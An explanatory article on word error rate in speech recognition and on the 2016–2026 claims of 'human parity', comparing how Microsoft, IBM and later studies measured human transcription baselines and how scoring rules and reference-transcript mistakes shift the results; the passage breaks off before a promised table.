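# What "human parity" means in speech recognition, and what a single word error rate leaves out

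## Word error rate and the meaning of "human parity"

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts speech into written text. Researchers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which is roughly the number of mistakes it makes per hundred words spoken. Since 2016, developers have reported systems whose WER on a set of test recordings is no higher than that of professional transcribers, a result usually called human parity.

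Word error rate is still the standard measure in speech recognition. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 collections of recordings, using only word error rate and speed.

### What a recogniser produces

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define speech recognition as mapping a waveform to the appropriate string of words. Older recognisers did this in stages. An acoustic model matched the audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model matched the sounds to written characters, and a language model assembled the characters into words and longer text. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that modern systems combine these stages in one model, which learns from years' worth of recordings paired with transcripts. Both kinds of system output an estimate of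 the most probable sequence of words, based partly on the sound and partly on which words tend to follow which in the training data.

A scorer counts the mistakes in that output by comparing it with a reference transcript, which a person has made and the scorer treats as correct. Engineers also call it the "ground truth" or "gold" transcript. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that transcribing by hand takes four to ten times the length of the recording. It also involves choices, such as whether to write "gonna" or "going to". A scorer comparing the texts word by word counts a different choice as a mistake unless someone has first rewritten both texts to a common form, which researchers call normalisation.

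### Aligning two transcripts

Suppose a caller says "the train to Leeds leaves at nine on Tuesday morning", and a recogniser outputs "train to Leeds leaves at five on a Tuesday morning". Both versions have ten words, and comparing them position by position gives eight mismatches. This overstates the recogniser's errors, because the missing "the" shifts the words after it by one place until the extra "a" realigns the two texts.

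Scorers therefore look for the minimum edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-word changes that turns the reference into the recogniser's output. There are three possible changes. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. For the sentence about the train, three changes are enough:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
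|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | the | train | to | Leeds | leaves | at | nine | on | – | Tuesday | morning |
| **Recogniser** | – | train | to | Leeds | leaves | at | five | on | a | Tuesday | morning |
| **Error** | deletion | | | | | | substitution | | insertion | | |

A computer can find this alignment without trying every possibility, by solving small versions of the problem first. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of changes that turns the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output. If the output is empty, every reference word is a deletion, so d(i, 0) = i. If the reference is empty, every output word is an insertion, so d(0, j) = j. Any other value is the smallest of three candidates:

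- d(i − 1, j) + 1, which treats the latest reference word as deleted;
- d(i, j − 1) + 1, which treats the latest output word as inserted;
- d(i − 1, j − 1), plus 0 if the two latest words match and 1 if they differ.

For two ten-word texts, this fills a grid of 11 × 11 cells. The route with the fewest edits starts with d(1, 0) = 1, for the deleted "the". The total stays at 1 while the five words from "train" to "at" match, rises to 2 where "five" replaces "nine", and reaches 3 at the inserted "a". The last cell, d(10, 10), gives the minimum number of edits, and retracing the route to it recovers the alignment in the table.

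Word error rate is the number of errors in the alignment divided by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. The word error rate in the example is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. All three mistakes count the same, though only one would cause someone to arrive at the platform four hours early.

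Error rates on real telephone speech can be much higher. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a speaker says "left the portable phone upstairs" and the recogniser outputs "love to portable form of stores". They count six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion in the whole utterance, which has 13 reference words, for a WER of 76.9%.

The standard scoring program is sclite, a free tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It differs from the textbook method above in one detail, the penalties it uses to choose an alignment. NIST's documentation gives a penalty of 3 for an insertion or deletion and 4 for a substitution, whereas the textbook method uses 1 for each. Once the alignment is chosen, every error counts as one, but the penalties can still affect the breakdown by error type. Suppose the reference is "very good" and the output is "good night".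 With equal penalties, two substitutions tie with deleting "very", keeping "good" and inserting "night". With sclite's penalties, the two substitutions total 8 and the deletion and insertion total 6, so the program reports a deletion and an insertion. The WER is 100% either way. Over longer mismatches the total can also shift slightly, but the breakdown is more sensitive to the penalties, so anyone comparing two transcribers' deletions should check that the same program aligned both.

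### Why the rate can pass 100%

Each word in the reference is counted once, as correct, substituted or deleted, so S + D can never exceed N. Insertions have no such limit, because they don't correspond to any word in the reference.

Harrington and colleagues give a small example from recordings of young men in Bradford and Leicester, where the system they tested transcribed "summer's" as "some of us". Under the usual rules that single misrecognition is one substitution and two insertions. If "summer's" had been the entire reference, the WER would have been 3 / 1, or 300%. (For their own analysis they counted it as one error, to avoid inflating the total.)

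Subtracting the WER from 100 does not give the percentage of words a system got right, because WER also counts inserted words. In the results NIST (2000) published for a public test of telephone speech, the best single system got 77.1% of the reference words correct, substituted 15.2% and deleted 7.7%, totaling 100%. Insertions added another 2.5%, so its WER was 25.4% rather than 22.9%.

### The NIST 2000 test set

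The recordings behind those results later became the main test set for claims of human parity. They come from Hub5, a NIST-sponsored evaluation whose task was to transcribe telephone conversations. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002) contains the transcripts of 40 English conversations, 20 from each of two collections.

The first collection is Switchboard, in which strangers talk by phone about a set topic. Texas Instruments gathered it in 1990 and 1991, according to *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993). An automatic operator took a volunteer's call, dialled a second volunteer, announced a topic from a list of about 70 and recorded each voice on its own channel. No two people spoke to each other more than once, and nobody got the same topic twice. The published corpus has about 2,400 calls by 543 speakers from across the United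 States. The 20 conversations in the test set come from the same project but were unreleased at the time.

The second collection, CallHome, is harder than the first for both machines and human transcribers. Canavan, Graff and Zipperlen (1997) report in *CALLHOME American English Speech* that most participants called family members or close friends and talked about whatever they liked for up to half an hour. People who know each other well leave a lot unsaid and use names and references that an outsider can't know.

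NIST counted 42,993 reference words in the whole set, about 21,000 in each half. The exact figure depends on what counts as a word. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, by Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, gives 21,400 words for Switchboard and 21,600 for CallHome in earlier work, but 20,200 for each in its own version. It attributes the difference to keeping contractions such as "I'm" as single words.

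### Kinds of word in conversation

Much of what people say on the telephone would never appear in a written text, and two kinds of sound matter especially for comparing transcribers. A hesitation is a sound such as "uh" or "um" that speakers make while looking for their next words, as in "I took it to, uh, the garage on Mill Road". A backchannel is a sound such as "uh-huh" or "mhm" that listeners make to show attention. "Uh" and "uh-huh" look similar on paper and can sound similar over a telephone line, but Stolcke and Droppo (2017) point out in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that they have opposite functions, because a hesitation claims or keeps the floor and a backchannel leaves it to the other person.

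The rest of the vocabulary divides roughly into function words and content words. Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "a", "of", "and", "it" and "is". Linguists call them a closed class because a language almost never gains a new one. They are short and very frequent, and speakers tend to pronounce them indistinctly. Harrington and colleagues note that a pronoun in spontaneous speech often shrinks to a single unstressed vowel, which leaves a recogniser little sound to work from. Content words carry the subject matter. They are an open class, which speakers add to all the time, and include nouns, verbs and adjectives. Harrington and colleagues also count names and numbers as content words. In the sentence about the train, the lost "the" and the added "a" are function words, while "nine" is a content word.

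The line between content words and function words is not always clear. Adverbs can be either, and Mansfield and colleagues, who sorted the words of the test set by computer, needed a list of function words to settle doubtful cases. They also set up a third class, conversational words, for hesitations, backchannels and discourse cues such as the "well" that opens a reply.

### Parity as a comparison of two rates

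To measure human performance, researchers have people transcribe the test recordings and then score the result as if it were a machine's output. The word error rate that comes out is the human baseline. A system has reached human parity when

WER of the system ≤ WER of the human transcribers

on the same recordings, with the same reference transcript and the same scoring rules. The reference is itself the work of people, so the human baseline records how far one set of transcribers departs from another. Some of those departures are plain mistakes and others are differences of judgement about what a mumbled phrase was.

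The inequality compares only totals. It holds whether a system makes the same mistakes as the transcribers or entirely different ones, as long as it makes no more of them. A transcriber's error profile is the distribution of their mistakes across error types, kinds of word, speakers and consequences, and two very different profiles can add up to the same rate. The margins can also be small. On 21,000 words, a lead of a tenth of a percentage point is about 21 errors.

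A claim of human parity applies only to a particular set of recordings, because error rates vary widely between kinds of speech. For good systems of 2023 and 2024, Jurafsky and Martin list rough word error rates of 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on Switchboard, 11% on CallHome and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. By late 2026, the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard were at about 2% for read speech and between 5% and 12% for spontaneous speech, according to Harrington and colleagues. Judging parity also requires a human error rate for the same recordings. People struggle with noisy dinner parties too, so 25.5% might be better or worse than they would manage.

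Microsoft announced in October 2016 that it had reached human parity, based on results for the NIST 2000 test set. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports those results in full. The claim is the best documented of its kind, because Stolcke and Droppo, and later Mansfield and colleagues, compared the mistakes in the human and machine transcripts from that work.

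## How the human error rate is measured

Microsoft got its human baseline from a large commercial vendor to which it already sent recordings every week. It used the vendor's transcripts to train and test its own recognisers. One week, Xiong and colleagues added the NIST 2000 conversations to the list without comment. They wanted to measure the professionals' usual error rate, and people may transcribe more carefully if they know researchers will score their work.

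### Microsoft's procedure, 2016

One person at the vendor transcribed the audio from scratch, then a second person listened to it and corrected the text. The transcribers did not produce several independent transcripts or meet to settle difficult passages. The test set made up under four hours of that week's batch, which contained dozens of hours of speech.

The transcribers heard only the short segments given to the recogniser, each a sentence or part of a sentence from one caller's side of the line. Xiong and colleagues note that this makes the job easier because the two voices are kept apart, but harder because the transcriber can't hear what the other person has just said. For example, a mumbled "on Friday" is easier to make out after "When is the plumber coming?" Stolcke and Droppo explain that the recogniser also treated every segment separately, so people and machine had the same audio.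 They acknowledge that this took away an advantage people normally have.

The vendor's word error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, scored under NIST's rules after its transcripts were partly rewritten to match the style of the reference. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. The larger gap, on CallHome, is about 65 errors in 21,600 words.

The 5.9% is the error rate of a commercial service with a second listener, working in its usual way on isolated fragments. Xiong and colleagues describe it in the body of their paper as an indication of how a trained professional does in "industry-standard speech transcript production", but in the abstract they call it "the human error rate". They did object to quoting one number for all conversation, since the service's error rate nearly doubled between Switchboard and CallHome. They also submitted the service's transcripts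 to the Linguistic Data Consortium for publication so that other researchers could examine them.

### The older figure of 4%

Before 2016, researchers usually quoted 4% as the human error rate for Switchboard. The number comes from Lippmann's *Speech Recognition by Machines and Humans* (1997), which compared people with machines on several kinds of speech. Xiong and colleagues found that Lippmann's source was a "personal communication", which the reference list credits to A. Martin in 1996.

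Lippmann describes how the 4% figure was measured. Court reporters and temporary employees had made the original Switchboard transcripts. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 of the transcribed words. They listened repeatedly to both sides of each conversation, inspected the waveform, and voted on passages that were faint, rapid or partly covered by the other speaker. Individual transcribers had an average error rate of 4% when measured against this expert consensus. The figure includes substitutions, deletions and insertions, as later word error rates do. However, Lippmann doesn't give the number of transcribers, and the conversations were not those of the NIST 2000 test set.

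In 1997, a rough estimate of the human error rate was good enough. The recogniser in Lippmann's comparison had an error rate of 43% on Switchboard, so it was far behind people whether their error rate was 4% or 6%. Once a machine reached 5.8%, that difference determined whether it had matched human performance.

### IBM and Appen's procedure, 2017

Researchers at IBM thought Microsoft's 5.9% looked high next to the 4%, so they measured human performance again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) used the same 40 conversations but a different procedure, which they agreed on with Appen, IBM's transcription supplier.

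Three people transcribed the whole test set independently, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked and corrected each version. All four were native speakers of US English, and Appen picked them for the quality of their past work. They studied the Linguistic Data Consortium's transcription guidelines, which cover details including contractions, hyphens, half-finished words and non-speech sounds. The first pass took each transcriber 12 to 14 times the length of the audio, or about 44 to 52 hours for the 3.7-hour test set, and they listened to the material three or four times. Checking took another 1.7 to 2 times the length of the audio, with one or two more listens.

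The results, with Microsoft's figures and IBM's own recogniser for comparison, were as follows:

| | Switchboard WER (%) | CallHome WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Appen transcriber 1, first pass | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Appen transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Appen transcriber 2, first pass | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Appen transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Appen transcriber 3, first pass | 5.7 | 8.0 |
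| Appen transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Microsoft's vendor, after checking | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Saon and colleagues used the best transcriber's error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as the human baseline. Both figures surprised them, because they had expected the Switchboard rate to be nearer to 4% and the CallHome rate to be much nearer to the 11.3% that Microsoft had measured for humans. Their recogniser was more accurate than Microsoft's on both collections, but they concluded that it had not reached human parity. They thought parity was within reach on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome.

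That conclusion is much firmer for CallHome than for Switchboard. Even Appen's least accurate CallHome transcript, transcriber 1's unchecked first pass, had an error rate of 8.7%, well below either machine's. On Switchboard, the result depends on the transcriber. IBM's error rate of 5.5% is higher than those of the checked transcripts by transcribers 2 and 3, but slightly lower than that of transcriber 1's. If Appen had used only transcriber 1, IBM could have announced parity on Switchboard with the same recogniser.

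### Why the two human baselines differ

Stolcke and Droppo, who had both worked on the Microsoft measurement, compared its procedure with IBM's. In IBM's, Appen knew about the experiment and actively took part. Its transcribers were selected for their track record and had learned the conventions behind the reference transcript. Three worked in parallel, and IBM reported the lowest of their three error rates on the test data. Stolcke and Droppo also learned from the IBM team that Appen's transcribers could listen to the entire conversation.

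In IBM's table, the three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. Reporting the best transcript instead of the average lowered the human baseline by about 0.2 percentage points on Switchboard and 0.6 on CallHome. Choosing the best transcriber after scoring usually understates that person's error rate, because the lowest of several measured rates is partly due to luck. Luck probably played a small part here, since transcriber 2 had the lowest error rate on both collections, before and after checking.

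Most of the gap remains after that correction. Both companies had a second listener check the transcripts, so the fair comparison is between the checked versions. On those, Appen's average error rate is still 0.6 points lower than the Microsoft vendor's on Switchboard and 3.9 points lower on CallHome.

Omitted words account for a large part of the CallHome difference. Saon and colleagues attribute their lower figure to a much lower deletion rate, and the published lists of common errors support this. Microsoft's vendor omitted "I" 73 times, and Appen's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. The ten words each omitted most often account for 444 of the vendor's deletions and 135 of the Appen transcriber's. That difference of 309 words equals 1.4 of the 4.5 percentage points between their error rates.

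Xiong and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why their vendor's staff left words out: they preferred not to write down anything they were unsure of, or they were under pressure to work quickly. More time should help with both. Harrington and colleagues cite four to ten times the length of the recording for transcription by hand, and Appen's transcribers spent longer than that on the first pass alone. Xiong and colleagues give no working time for Microsoft's vendor, so how much longer Appen took is unknown. Stolcke and Droppo count 12 to 18 listening passes for the IBM experiment, but that total covers three transcripts, each of which had four to six.

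Hearing the whole conversation could also have mattered more on CallHome, with its private names and references, than on Switchboard. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that a transcriber who follows a call from start to finish gets used to the speakers' vocabulary and way of speaking. Even so, Appen's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times for someone named "Bentsy" in the reference transcript.

The training in conventions is harder to judge. A transcriber who knows how the Linguistic Data Consortium writes contractions and broken-off words will match its reference transcript more often, even if they hear no better. Stolcke and Droppo similarly argue that agreed rules for resolving truly ambiguous speech make transcribers agree more often without showing that they understood the speaker. Neither company varied one condition at a time, so the available results can't separate the effects of selection,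 training, time and context.

### Careful and quick transcription

The Linguistic Data Consortium had already measured how much transcribers' effort affects their agreement, using a later NIST test set from 2003. It contained telephone calls from Switchboard and from Fisher, a larger collection made in the early 2000s, but nothing from CallHome. According to Stolcke and Droppo, transcripts of those calls by different people disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when the transcribers worked very carefully and on 9.6% when they used a faster method called quick transcription. The quick method took about five times the length of the audio, according to Woodland and Chan (2003), *Some Results on CTS Quick Transcription and Fisher Data*. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, found the same pattern beyond telephone calls. They compared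 transcripts in three languages and five genres, and careful methods gave higher agreement than quick ones. Transcribers also tended to agree more about planned speech than about spontaneous speech.

These figures measure how often transcribers disagree with each other, not how often one transcriber is wrong. If two transcribers each get 2% of the words wrong, in different places, their transcripts will disagree on about 4% of words. Each transcriber's error rate could therefore be considerably lower than the 4.1% to 4.5% disagreement rate for careful transcription. That rate does not confirm Lippmann's 4%, although the numbers are almost the same.

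Microsoft also trained its system mostly on quick transcripts of Fisher calls. Xiong and colleagues point out that the system's error rate was far below the level of noise in those transcripts. This is possible because scattered mistakes by many transcribers tend to cancel out over 2,000 hours of recordings, although habits they all share do not.

Combining several people's transcripts can give a much lower error rate than a single careful listener achieves. Lippmann describes an experiment in which 15 people transcribed business news read aloud in an office with some background noise. Individual listeners got 1.9% of the words wrong, but a majority vote among three listeners lowered the error rate to 0.5%. In a similar experiment with sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, voting halved the error rate. Lippmann used the majority-vote figure as the human baseline in the first case and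 the individual average in the second. He had reasons for both choices, but the opposite choices would have roughly quadrupled the first baseline and halved the second.

The human error rate also depends on who is listening. In another experiment that Lippmann reviews, 20 native speakers of American or British English misheard 2.6% of the words in a set of newspaper sentences. Ten Dutch listeners got 7.4% of the words wrong in the same sentences.

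Stolcke and Droppo base their answer to IBM on this lack of a natural stopping point. They say that Microsoft never set out to find the limits of human accuracy. They agree that IBM made a much more thorough attempt, but doubt that it succeeded. A later experiment could use more transcribers, or let them confer about passages where they disagree, and the human error rate would presumably fall again. Stolcke and Droppo ask "where to draw the line on human effort" and call the human benchmark a moving target.

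This is a good argument against treating 5.1% as the true human error rate, but a weaker defence of the 2016 claim, at least for CallHome. Appen's transcriber 1, working alone and before anyone had checked the text, had an error rate 2.3 percentage points lower than that of Microsoft's system. A well-briefed professional who took the time could therefore beat the system on a first pass.

### Microsoft's later claims

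In 2017 Microsoft accepted the harder target for Switchboard and announced a system with an error rate of 5.1%, equal to that of Appen's best transcriber. Xconomy's *Microsoft Can Recognize Speech as Well as Humans on Switchboard Task* quotes Xuedong Huang, who led the company's speech group, as saying that people agree more closely on the words spoken when they "expend more care and effort". Three people transcribed the speech separately, and the 5.1% comes from one person's transcript, with corrections by the senior checker. Xconomy is therefore only partly right to attribute the lower human figure to the use of several people.

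The new system's language model used the entire history of a conversation to predict the next words. In Microsoft's 2016 comparison, both the recogniser and the people worked on one segment at a time. Appen's transcribers also had access to earlier parts of the call, so the new system's 5.1% error rate on Switchboard can reasonably be compared with their 5.1%. Xconomy gives no figure for the system on CallHome, where the human baseline was 6.8%.

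The original paper also changed when Xiong, Droppo and colleagues published it in a journal in 2017. Its title went from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* to *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. In the report's abstract, they had written that they "measure the human error rate" on the test set. In the journal, they measure "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription". The four error rates are the same, and according to the abstract the system still slightly outperforms the human benchmark. But they now conclude that such systems, given enough training data of the right kind, are "approximating human parity". The new wording describes the experiment better. A company deciding whether to replace a bulk transcription service would want the comparison that Microsoft made in 2016, but someone asking how well people can understand a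 telephone call would want something closer to IBM's.

### Crowd workers and borrowed baselines

Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues (2022) complain in *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* that the public sometimes mistook the Switchboard figures for a general human error rate.

An earlier human baseline, for speech read aloud, dates from 2015, when the developers of Deep Speech 2 compared their recogniser with crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) reports that on two sets of *Wall Street Journal* articles the crowd workers had error rates of 5.03% and 8.08%, while the recogniser had 3.60% and 4.98%. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, the rates were 5.83% for the crowd workers and 5.33% for the recogniser.

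Those error rates are high for people listening to clear recordings of written English. In the experiments that Lippmann reviewed, listeners had error rates of about 1% to 2.6% on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The results are not strictly comparable, because these listeners heard different sentences from the crowd workers and the experimenters corrected obvious spelling mistakes before scoring. Still, the crowd workers' rates probably reflect the conditions of anonymous online piecework more than the limits of human hearing.

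McGuire concludes from the Deep Speech 2 and Microsoft results that human error can be as low as 5.8% for both read and spontaneous speech. He describes the best recognisers as approaching human accuracy on sentences read by non-native English speakers, but he tested no human transcribers on those recordings. His baseline came from different transcribers listening to different speakers, and IBM's transcribers had already achieved a lower error rate on spontaneous speech eight years earlier.

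*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a further difficulty with the LibriSpeech comparison. By 2021 the best recogniser had an error rate of 1.4% on the clean LibriSpeech recordings, about a quarter of the crowd workers' rate. Yet on other collections, recognisers trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a human transcriber. Radford and colleagues suspect that the comparison measures different abilities in people and machines. A person usually has little or no practice with the type of material in the test, so the human rate shows how well people cope with unfamiliar recordings. The machine has usually trained on many hours of very similar speech.

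The same objection applies to Switchboard, where the recognisers had trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone conversation. Saon and colleagues found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers were also in the training data. This overlap may not have helped much. Stolcke and Droppo calculated that Microsoft's system averaged 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the other four. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same difference, at 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers seem to have been harder to understand. But four speakers is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't address the larger advantage of having trained on so many calls of the same kind.

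### Professional services compared with Whisper

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built the recogniser Whisper to reduce this difference, and they tested it on collections it had not trained on. To compare it with humans, they had five professional services transcribe 25 recordings of broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings. Four of the services used only human transcribers, and the fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance.

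The services that relied on people alone were more accurate than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. The computer-assisted service had the lowest error rate, 1.15 points below Whisper's. Radford and colleagues concluded that Whisper was very close to human accuracy. The results support that claim, which is more modest than parity. Their baseline measures the transcripts a customer would have received in 2022. It is similar to Microsoft's but covers several suppliers and a wider range of recordings.

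The fifth service also raises a problem for anyone ordering a human baseline today. If professionals correct a machine's draft, their error rate no longer measures how well people transcribe on their own.

### Three people correcting the same draft

Gref and colleagues wanted to measure a human error rate for German oral history interviews, in which witnesses to historical events tell their stories, often with strong emotion or a regional accent. They could not afford a commercial two-pass procedure, so they used their own recogniser for the first pass. Three employees of a history museum foundation in Bonn then corrected the same machine draft independently. All three had an academic background in history, but none was a professional transcriber. They worked through ten hours of video and marked the emotions they perceived as they went.

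Gref and colleagues had no separate reference transcript, so they treated each person's transcript in turn as the reference and scored the other two against it. The six comparisons gave error rates from 7.8% to 9.5%, averaging 8.7%. The average falls to 7.6% if the scorer ignores hesitations and capital letters, which matter more in German than in English. Their recogniser's best average error rate was 15.6%, on a test portion of under two hours.

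The 8.7% measures how much three careful amateurs disagree after correcting the same machine draft. Sharing a draft should make the figure too low, because any machine mistake that all three overlooked counts as agreement. Gref and colleagues expect that people working from scratch would have differed more. The transcribers could also see the speakers' lips and replay neighbouring segments, which the recogniser could not. However, more rounds of correction might have lowered the figure by bringing the three versions closer together. The shared draft probably also favours the recogniser slightly, since its score improves wherever a reference keeps one of the draft's mistakes. Even so, the recogniser's error rate was almost twice the human rate, and Gref and colleagues judged that it would have to halve its errors before it could replace manual transcription in most uses.

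### Religious radio, 2026

A more recent baseline comes from the Pew Research Center, which automatically transcribed about 172,000 hours of American religious radio. Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues checked the machine transcripts of 599 clips, each just under a minute long, against human transcripts (*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, 2026). A second person independently transcribed 100 of the clips. The two human versions differed by 2.57%, and the machine's differed from the human reference by 5.14%.

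Bestvater and colleagues call the gap modest and describe automatic transcription as approaching the level of agreement between people. That is fair in percentage points, but the machine's error rate is exactly twice the human one. The machine's rate is also for a single system, built on OpenAI's Whisper large-v3-turbo, and other recognisers may do better. The human rate is lower than any of those for telephone calls, probably in large part because of the material. Sermons, news bulletins and advertisements are mostly planned speech with good sound quality, which people find easier to transcribe consistently.

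The two rates come from samples of different sizes, and Bestvater and colleagues give no separate machine score for the 100 clips that two people transcribed. This could matter because the machine's error rate varied between kinds of programme, such as religious services (3.9%) and phone-ins (7.6%). If phone-ins made up a smaller share of the 100 clips than of the full set, the comparison would make the machine look worse than it was, and a larger share would make it look better.

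## What the reference transcript and scoring rules add to the score

A word error rate measures how far a transcript is from one reference under one set of scoring rules. Correcting the reference or changing the rules changes the error rate, even though the transcript stays the same.

### NIST's rules for telephone speech

People spell conversational sounds in many ways. For the 2000 evaluation, NIST supplied a file of normalisation rules that merge different spellings of words like "uh-huh" and replace every hesitation with the same token, so that "uh" and "um" count as one word. Hesitations in the reference are optional. If the reference is "I took it to, uh, the garage", a transcriber can leave out the "uh" without penalty. But writing "oh" in its place counts as a substitution, and adding an "uh" that the reference lacks counts as an insertion.

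Under these rules, a transcriber can be charged with an error for writing down a hesitation but never for leaving one out. Microsoft therefore deleted all hesitations from its recogniser's output before scoring, as Stolcke and Droppo mention in a footnote.

For IBM's experiment, Saon and colleagues list the most common errors of Appen's best transcriber on Switchboard, which include 14 inserted hesitations and 12 hesitations written where the reference has a broken-off word. Deleting the transcriber's hesitations would have removed all 26 errors and lowered the word error rate by about 0.12 percentage points. The most common insertions by Microsoft's vendor include no hesitations, so Microsoft may have deleted them from the human transcripts too.

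Broken-off words are optional as well. According to Mansfield and colleagues, if a speaker says only "t-", the transcriber can omit it or write a word such as "the" or "those". A similar change to the rules for broadcast news made fragments, hesitations and unintelligible or foreign words optional. *Challenges in BN Recognition* reports that this change lowered the word error rate on 1996 test data by one percentage point, with no change to any recogniser.

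Stolcke and Droppo admit that Microsoft used some trial and error on the test data when it rewrote its vendor's transcripts to match the reference's style, and that this was effectively "cheating" in favour of the human transcribers. The rewriting therefore made parity harder for the machine to reach, but they don't say how much harder.

Even after this rewriting, some of the remaining errors were differences in spelling. The vendor's transcribers wrote "hmm" 12 times on Switchboard where the reference has a hesitation, and each one counted as a substitution. The machine's lead on Switchboard was 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 errors, so treating "hmm" as a hesitation would have removed more than half of that lead. The machine also had five errors for writing "jeeze" instead of "jeez".

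### Rescoring the 2016 transcripts

Mansfield and colleagues obtained the human and machine transcripts from Microsoft and rescored them in 2021. They followed NIST's evaluation plan closely but could not reproduce the earlier error rates, because Microsoft had not described its text cleaning in detail. The table shows Microsoft's original rates, the earlier rates that Mansfield and colleagues tried to match, and their own.

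| | Original WER (%) | Earlier WER cited in 2021 (%) | Rescored WER, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, machine | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Switchboard, human | 5.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| CallHome, machine | 11.0 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| CallHome, human | 11.3 | 13.3 | 14.0 |

The first two columns probably differ because the scorers averaged differently. Microsoft's original rates divide all errors by all words, so speakers who talk more count for more. The Switchboard figures in the second column match per-speaker averages that Stolcke and Droppo calculated, which count each speaker equally.

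On CallHome, the choice of average changes whether the machine or the human transcribers have the lower error rate. Two people who spoke only briefly had machine error rates of 37.5% and 64.7%, partly because the system treated each side of the line as a single speaker. Without them, Stolcke and Droppo's speaker averages are 11.8% for the machine and 12.7% for the human transcribers. Including them raises the machine's average to about 13.7%, close to the 13.6% in the table and higher than the human 13.3%.

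Mansfield and colleagues suspect that normalisation, possibly of contractions, caused the remaining differences. Counting contractions such as "I'm" as one word made their Switchboard reference about 1,200 words shorter. With the same number of errors, this would raise an error rate of 5.8% to 6.1%. The number of errors can also change. If a recogniser outputs "it" for "I'm", it makes one error, a substitution, but if the scorer first expands "I'm" to "I am", the same output has two errors, a substitution and a deletion.

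The rescoring left the machine's lead on Switchboard at 0.1 points but widened it on CallHome from 0.3 to 1.1. Stolcke and Droppo had found no significant difference between human and machine on any of three tests. After rescoring, Mansfield and colleagues found a significant difference, in the machine's favour, on only the sign test, which compares how often each transcript has fewer errors in an utterance. The machine still matches the vendor under both sets of rules, but differences of a few tenths of a point depend heavily on the scoring.

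### Speakers in both the training and test data

The choice of speakers in a test set can also favour a machine. Thirty-six of the Switchboard test speakers are also in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues objected to this overlap because they considered their acoustic models very good at memorising speech patterns from training. They also reported results on four test sets that had not been used for more than a decade.

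Stolcke and Droppo replied that the other four speakers were also harder for people, by about the same proportion, and that the machine's higher error rate on those four was well within the normal variation between speakers.

### Mistakes in the reference transcript

Reference transcripts contain mistakes as well as choices of style. Mansfield and colleagues cite a project at Mississippi State University that corrected Switchboard transcripts containing about three million words. The project reported an 8% reduction in word error rate, while a later comparison of the same transcripts put the reduction at 5%, apparently because the transcription conventions differed.

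A more recent example is VoxPopuli, a widely used test set of recordings from the European Parliament. In one English clip the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript begins "Mr President". Scoring therefore counts two insertion errors against a recogniser that correctly outputs "Thank you" and none against one that omits it.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) used such mistakes to look for benchmark fitting in 11 open models. Benchmark fitting means matching the habits and mistakes of a known test set without recognising speech any better. The researchers work at Hume AI, which develops voice AI.

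To find errors in the reference transcripts without checking every clip by hand, they used a panel of four of these models, chosen because their transcripts closely matched the sounds in the recordings. They flagged an error wherever all four models agreed on a correction. When testing a model from the panel, they used the corrections that the other three agreed on.

The panel flagged 1,113 errors in 745 clips, about 40% of the total. The errors affected roughly 3% of reference words. Lebryk and colleagues compared part of the list with human corrections, which included 93% of the flagged errors in that part. The panel missed some errors that people had found, but most of those were formatting differences.

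They then counted how often each model's output contained the mistaken reference text instead of the correction. The six models with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors. Every model with a word error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10% of them.

The first column of the table gives these rates, and the other three give results from further tests. The second column uses errors that people found. For the third, Lebryk and colleagues added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each VoxPopuli clip. The fourth covers new parliamentary recordings from June 2026.

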